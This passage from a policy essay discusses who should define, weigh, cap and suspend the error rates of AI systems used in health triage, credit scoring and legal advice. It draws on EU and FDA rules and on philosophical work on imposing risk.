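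The European Union's Digital Omnibus removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A hospital supplier and a credit-scoring company can therefore each design monitoring that suits their work, but a provider can also choose a monthly comparison that will almost never raise an alarm.

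It is not entirely clear when the monitoring duty starts. The Omnibus delayed the main requirements for high-risk systems but did not expressly delay the monitoring article. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a policy tracker, treats monitoring and incident reporting as having applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify those systems as high-risk take effect later, so a provider could dispute that date.

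Drift also exposes a weakness in the exemption for older systems, which lasts until the provider significantly changes the design. If a credit model gets worse because its applicants have changed, its design is still the same, so it stays exempt.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device get advance approval for a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes the maker expects to make and how it will test them. According to *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, makers can themselves document changes within the plan, but changes outside it need a focused review or a new submission. These plans deal well with the maker's updates but do much less when the patients change and the model has not been updated.

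The FDA has mostly offered advice on this. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes draft guidance that makers "should have" a plan for monitoring performance after sale. In 2025 the FDA also asked the public how to measure AI devices in real use and detect drift. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that the request set no new expectations for makers. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance among the agency's 2026 priorities and describes them as still to come.

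RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that industry groups want to rely on existing requirements such as complaint handling, customer feedback and the control of faulty products. These should catch a device that breaks, but they are poorly suited to an error rate that rises from 3% to 4.5%, because each patient sees only one decision and has no reason to suspect that errors are becoming more common.

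Under Regulation B, an American credit rule, a lender that has to revalidate its scoring system must also adjust it as necessary to maintain its predictive ability. The regulation sets no interval, and its official commentary requires only that revalidation be frequent enough to keep the system statistically sound. In their 2011 guidance, bank regulators told banks to review each model at least once a year. Even an annual review may come too late in a crisis, and because it will usually examine defaults among approved borrowers, it could miss a rise in wrongful refusals.

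### Who pays for the audit and who can stop the system

If a clinician takes 15 minutes to review a case and costs £100 an hour, auditing 500 cases a month costs £150,000 a year. A large hospital might afford that for its most dangerous system but not for all of them. Twenty hospitals that used the same version could share the audit for £7,500 each. A shared audit is good at detecting faults in the software, which affect every hospital, but bad at detecting local ones. If one hospital's error rate rose from 3% to 10% while the rest stayed at 3%, the combined rate would rise only to 3.35%. Each hospital would still need to audit a small sample of its own cases and have a way to report sudden problems.

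The cost of testing should be divided according to what causes the drift. The provider should pay for a full retest whenever it changes the model, since it decides when to do so and profits from the product. The deployer should pay for routine audits, because it knows its own patients or borrowers and can see when local practice changes. The provider should not choose the cases or mark the answers in either kind of test. A regulator will probably have to require lenders' audits to cover some refused applicants, because the lender bears the cost and those applicants get most of the benefit.

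The power to suspend a system needs to be closer to the people it affects. At Michigan, the hospital's clinical AI committee took the sepsis model out of use without waiting for the supplier or a regulator. Every deployer should name somebody who can suspend a system, even at night and at weekends, and whose budget or bonus does not depend on keeping it running.

The deployer also needs a contract that requires notice of updates and lets it keep the old version until it has tested the new one. A hospital that runs the software on its own computers can usually insist on this. A small law firm that uses a public chatbot cannot, because the supplier may replace the model overnight and withdraw the old one. The firm's only way to enforce its limit is to stop using the chatbot until it has tested the new model.

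## Deciding who makes which part of the decision

A law firm that stops using a chatbot until it has tested the new model is exercising one of five powers over a tolerable failure rate. At the health line, the five are:

1. Defining an error, for example by deciding whether advice to see a doctor tomorrow counts as a missed emergency.
2. Weighing errors against each other, by deciding how many needless trips to hospital are as bad as one missed emergency.
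3. Setting the ceiling, the highest error rate at which anyone may use the system.
4. Reducing errors further below the ceiling, for example with the nurse call-back.
5. Suspending the system.

One organisation could hold all five powers, but none is well placed to use them all.

| Power | Who knows enough | Who profits from a lenient answer | Who can be held to account | Who can enforce the answer |
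|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining an error | Clinicians, and callers who got useless advice | Provider | Professional body or regulator | Regulator |
| Weighing errors | People who have lived with each error, once they know how common it is | Whoever pays for only one of the errors | The authority that adopts the weights | Regulator |
| Setting the ceiling | Nobody alone: the provider has test results and the deployer knows how well its nurses do | Provider and deployer | Regulator | Regulator |
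| Reducing errors further | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer, if it publishes the safeguards it rejected | Regulator |
| Suspending the system | Deployer's staff, who see failures first | Provider and deployer | A named person at the deployer | Deployer at once, or the regulator if the deployer refuses |

Misuse of any of these powers harms callers, but their special knowledge is mainly about the weights. The deployer knows the most about further safeguards but also saves the most by skipping them, so its decisions about safeguards most need an outside check.

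Whoever makes one part of the decision can use it to undo a part made by someone else. Levy and Perl suggest that the regulator treat a ceiling as a budget and divide it among different kinds of failure according to how often each situation arises. Suppose a regulator instead set a ceiling of 10% for missed emergencies and let the provider divide it. The provider could allow itself to miss 5% of chest-pain emergencies (40% of all emergencies), 30% of severe asthma attacks (10% of all emergencies) and 10% of the rest. The overall rate would be 10%, but 30% of people with severe asthma attacks would be told to stay at home.

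### When one party may impose a risk on another

Standard risk analysis accepts a risk if the total benefits outweigh the total expected harm. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that this ignores who bears the risk. He gives the example of a factory with a gas leak. A repairer could fix it but would have a 90% chance of dying. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairer causes 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas causes ten, but Hansson argues that a rational person could still refuse to send the repairer. Many people would think it wrong to accept ten expected deaths to spare the repairer, but most of them would probably still feel that they owed the repairer a justification beyond the lower number of expected deaths.

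Hansson therefore starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, and asks what can override it. Requiring everyone's consent would let each of us veto everyone else's driving. Requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed to it would also stop nearly all traffic. Hansson answers that people may exchange risks, each putting up with some that benefit others. Someone may expose a person to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

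Most callers to the health line could accept System A on these terms, because it misses 20 of every 200 emergencies while the nurses miss 68. But A misses four in ten emergencies among callers who need an interpreter. If the nurses missed only three in ten, these callers would be worse off with A, and the benefit to everyone else would not justify that to them.

The rule is harder to apply to a borrower whom a lender wrongly refuses. The lender could say that it has only withheld a benefit, whereas Hansson's right concerns damage to things like health and property. If wrongful refusals do count, it matters whether the borrower can go elsewhere. Another lender that uses different evidence may approve the loan, so the borrower can still benefit from the credit system as a whole. If every lender buys the same score, they all repeat the same mistake. The case for an outside limit is therefore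 stronger for a widely shared score than for one lender's own model.

Hansson thinks it matters morally whether people take a risk or have it imposed on them, and a tenant with no lawyer chooses to use a chatbot. But van Lier and colleagues warn that people may accept a technology only because they lack information or realistic alternatives. The tenant's choice therefore doesn't excuse the provider from disclosing how often the chatbot is wrong.

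Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and much depends on what "equitable" means. A regulator can use the rule to identify the people to whom it must justify a limit, but not to work out what the limit should be.

### Risks spread over many people

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, requires that an action be justifiable to each person it affects. Small complaints can't be added together, so no number of headaches can outweigh one death. The theory is harder to apply when nobody knows who will be harmed. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends an "ex ante" version, which judges an action by each person's prospects before the outcome is known.

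*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the view through Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines.

| | What happens to the children |
|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | All survive, but each has one leg permanently paralysed |
| Vaccine 2 | Each has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death |
| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 stay healthy, but 1,000 identified children are certain to die |

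Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1 because it gives every child better prospects. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the expected value for each child is 9.99 with Vaccine 2 and 8 with Vaccine 1. Vaccine 3 results in about as many deaths as Vaccine 2, but Frick ranks it last because nobody could justify it to the 1,000 children who would have no chance of surviving.

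Suppose two triage systems each miss 20 of 200 emergencies. One misses them at random, and the other misses every emergency among people with a particular illness. On Frick's view, every caller could accept the first system if it did better than the nurses, but people with that illness could reject the second. This is a good argument for separate limits on failure rates for the most dangerous kinds of case.

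Rüger objects that the ex ante view gives too much weight to whether we know who the victim is. In one example, a villain has 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 strong and one weak. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the strong ones, leaving 25 people disfigured but with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, you should save her under contractualism. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Each hostage's expected value is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if the villain shoots at the others, so under the ex ante view the person in the weak box dies. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change the answer.

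The same problem could arise with AI. A provider that never breaks down its errors by group doesn't know who the likely victims are, which makes its system easier to justify on the ex ante view. Frick partly answers this. Rüger recounts a similar vaccine case in which Frick allows doctors to go ahead without identifying the doomed children, but only because the test would be very expensive. A provider that already has thousands of test results can break them down cheaply, so it couldn't use that excuse, though a provider that would have to find tens of thousands of extra patients might be able to.

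The rival "ex post" view gives full weight to any harm that someone will foreseeably suffer, even if nobody yet knows who. It protects the hostage in the weak box, but it is a poor guide to setting a failure rate. Someone will eventually die after a missed emergency whether the health line uses System A, System B or nurses. The strongest individual complaint is the same in all three cases, so the view gives no clear reason to prefer 20 misses to 80. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people live under, which seems closer to what a regulator needs.

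The ex ante view is harder to defend for credit, because the people who benefit may not be the ones who lose. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses people who live under flight paths but never fly. If ten million of them each have a one-in-a-million chance of being badly hurt by falling debris, about ten will be. The ex ante view allows the flights because each person's risk is tiny. But Endörfer argues that the same reasoning can justify only compensation discounted for how unlikely the injury was, which would be callous to someone who had lost an arm.

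Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants and each refusal costs the applicant $500. Before the lender decides, each good applicant has an expected loss of $50, but those wrongly refused lose $500 each. Endörfer is concerned with severe injuries, and losing a loan is usually less serious. Compensation is also harder to arrange for loans because a refused borrower, unlike an injured farmer, doesn't know about the mistake. A lender that wants to justify its errors by promising to put them right must therefore look for them first.

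For people without a lawyer, the ex ante view depends on what they would otherwise do. A tenant who would have a 10% chance of missing a deadline on their own is better off using a chatbot that lowers the chance to 4%. Someone facing deportation is worse off using it if they would otherwise have gone to a free legal clinic, where the chance is 1%. The provider could justify the chatbot to both only by sending the person facing deportation to the clinic.

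### Whether the people affected should have a say

The democratic argument is that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, even if experts would decide just as well. It is strongest for triage, where voters who choose a limit are largely choosing it for themselves, because almost anyone might need to ring the health line one day.

Voting works less well for credit. If refusing more people with short credit histories lowers interest rates for everyone else, a majority might vote for it. A person facing deportation usually can't vote where the decision is made. In these cases, people need representation as applicants or clients as well as voters, and a ceiling on failure rates that the majority can't easily raise.

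In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, partly because he finds the case for it weak. *Don’t Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* argues that several common objections are misconceived, but accepts that there may be real drawbacks. Cost is one of the more serious worries, although a hospital could spread it by applying one jury's weights to several systems.

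People's input also has to affect the result. *Going public* (2023), a study of public participation in commercial AI labs, found that taking part gave people no decision-making power.

### The case for and against each decision-maker

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) recommends identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it, and then looking for troubling combinations. When a lender sets its own limit on wrongful refusals, for example, it decides and benefits, but only the refused borrowers, who do neither, are exposed to the harm.

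Providers arguably have the most technical knowledge. They know how their models were trained and can fix a fault for every customer at once. But Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, point out that a commercial provider has an incentive to settle doubtful questions in whatever way costs it least. They cite Google's 2023 announcement, made when it was worried about competition from OpenAI, that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted. They concede that Google may have been too cautious before, but object to it changing its standard for commercial reasons.

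A deployer knows things that no provider can, such as whether a nurse is free tonight and how full the local hospital is. But it also has a budget, and a health line saves money by cutting the call-back, while callers and their families bear most of the harm from the extra missed emergencies.

Professions are well suited to defining errors, because it takes a doctor to tell a bad decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly. But they may also protect their own members' interests. Lawyers who keep chatbots from giving legal advice protect clients from wrong answers, but also protect themselves from cheaper competition. Credit has no comparable profession with a duty to applicants. Technical standards bodies are a poor substitute because, according to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, they are typically made up of industry insiders with little experience of human rights.

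The people affected have the strongest claim to set the weights, because they live with the results. But most of them have little time to study error rates, and the few who volunteer may not resemble those the system fails most often.

A regulator or legislature can make everyone obey the same ceiling. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that the European Commission has called judging acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility". But the industry may capture a regulator, and politics can delay or reverse its rules. The EU postponed its accuracy duties for credit scoring by 16 months, and American agencies abandoned disparate-impact enforcement without any new evidence that lenders' models had become fairer.

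Courts can consider the circumstances of a single patient or borrower, which an average failure rate doesn't reflect, and they can order compensation. But they act only after the harm and see one case at a time. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that some harmful patterns don't show up in any individual decision, so an institution has to monitor all the decisions together and have the power to correct them. A judge who hears about one missed heart attack can't tell whether the system misses 5% of them or 50%. Such cases would be easier to judge if a regulator had already set a maximum failure rate, and Levy and Perl suggest that a certified failure rate could become a legal benchmark.

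An appeal process has its own error threshold. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) suggests giving people grounds for appeal when changes to their details move an algorithm's result by more than a set amount. With a threshold of 10 percentiles, about 40% of the changes would trigger a review, which would burden the reviewers. With a threshold of 20, about 8% would, but some people with a legitimate complaint might be turned away. The paper proposes that affected people help set the threshold for each field.

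### Letting the provider set the limit and disclose it

In the simplest arrangement, the provider makes every choice but must publish its definitions and error rates. This is quick and can work when the buyer has the expertise to compare products. For example, a hospital can choose System A over System B after reading that A misses 20 of 200 emergencies and B misses 80.

The hospital might also choose B. If each needless trip costs £300, B's 1,470 fewer false alarms would save £441,000 per 10,000 callers. The callers, who would suffer the 60 extra missed emergencies, have no part in the purchase.

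Disclosure helps borrowers even less. A lender could publish the default rates on its loans, but not its rate of wrongful refusals, which it wouldn't know.

A legal chatbot could warn tenants that it omits the court deadline in 4% of the answers that should include it, but a tenant still couldn't tell whether their own answer was one of them. The provider could make the warning more useful by adding the court's phone number and advising the tenant to check the deadline there, but it would then be relying on the tenant to catch the chatbot's errors.

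### Letting a regulator set everything

A regulator with all five powers could require System A to miss no more than 10% of emergencies, order every health line to use the nurse call-back, and reserve the right to suspend the system. The rules would be clear, but a rural line with no nurse at night might have to close. Suspension would also be too slow. If a faulty update cut A's sensitivity to 40%, it would miss 120 emergencies a month, compared with 68 for the nurses. If the regulator took a month to switch back to nurses, there would be 52 extra misses, whereas a manager who switched back after a day would limit them to about two.

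This arrangement is much better than disclosure at uncovering credit errors, because a regulator can order every lender to approve a random sample of the applicants it would refuse. Lenders have little reason to do this voluntarily while their competitors avoid the cost. But protection everywhere then depends on one authority. If a new government tells the regulator to stop, no other body has the data or the power to continue.

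In legal advice, a regulator might set the ceiling too low. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 tenants would miss a deadline on their own and 40 would miss it with the best available chatbot. A 2% ceiling would ban the chatbot and cause 60 more tenants to miss their deadlines. The public would probably blame the regulator for the 40 failures if it allowed the chatbot, but never hear about the 60 extra failures if it banned it, so the regulator has a motive to be too cautious.

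### Dividing authority

The third arrangement splits the five powers between a regulator and the deployer. The public advises on the weights, and every decision gets an outside check.

| Power | Who decides | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Defining an error | Regulator, advised by the profession and affected people | Courts |
| Weighing errors | Regulator, after a citizens' jury or similar process | Published reasons for departing from the jury's answer |
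| Setting the ceiling | Regulator, for each important group and type of case | Legislature and courts |
| Reducing errors further | Deployer | Regulator, using the published list of rejected safeguards |
| Suspending the system | Deployer | Regulator |

Suppose the health line's jury prefers to catch 95% of emergencies, which would cause 3,400 false alarms per 10,000 callers. The regulator, worried about crowded hospitals, limits false alarms to 25% of callers without an emergency, or 2,450. System A can't satisfy both. The regulator's limit should take precedence because the regulator is accountable for it. The health line can then leave A at its usual threshold and add the nurse call-back, which cuts missed emergencies from 20 to 14 and raises false alarms only from 1,960 to 2,010.

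Callers and staff could also have a role in suspending the system. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes a right to interrupt automated systems that control buildings, power and transport, with thresholds set through local deliberation. The paper's evidence comes from simulations, and it acknowledges that people might use overrides strategically. A cautious version for the health line would require a manager to review the system the same day if several clinicians or families reported the same kind of missed emergency.

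For credit, suppose the regulator limits wrongful refusals to 30% of good applicants in every group and requires random approvals to measure the rate. The lender in the earlier comparison of long and short credit histories refuses 340 of the 800 good applicants with short histories and must cut that to 240. If it does this by approving more of the applicants it can't tell apart, it has to make about 147 extra loans, of which 47 will default. At $5,000 lost per default and $500 earned per repaid loan, this costs about $185,000. The lender therefore has a strong reason to buy rent records or other evidence that would identify good borrowers for less.

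A lender could also meet the ceiling by discouraging people with short credit histories from applying. People who never apply aren't counted as refusals, so the regulator would have to track who applies as well as who is approved.

Dividing authority also makes it easier to avoid blame. After a death, the health line could blame the regulator's ceiling, the regulator could blame the jury's weights, and the provider could blame the health line's choice of threshold. Each body should therefore record its decision and reasons before anyone uses the system, so a court can tell which decision was at fault.

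The arrangement is weakest for legal advice, because a tenant who uses a general chatbot at home has no deployer to add safeguards or suspend it. Only the provider can do either, and it profits from keeping the chatbot running. A court or legal-aid charity could act as the deployer by choosing a chatbot, testing it on local deadlines and withdrawing it if it got worse. But people would still use other chatbots, and the regulator could protect those people only if it had power over companies that say they offer information rather than legal advice.
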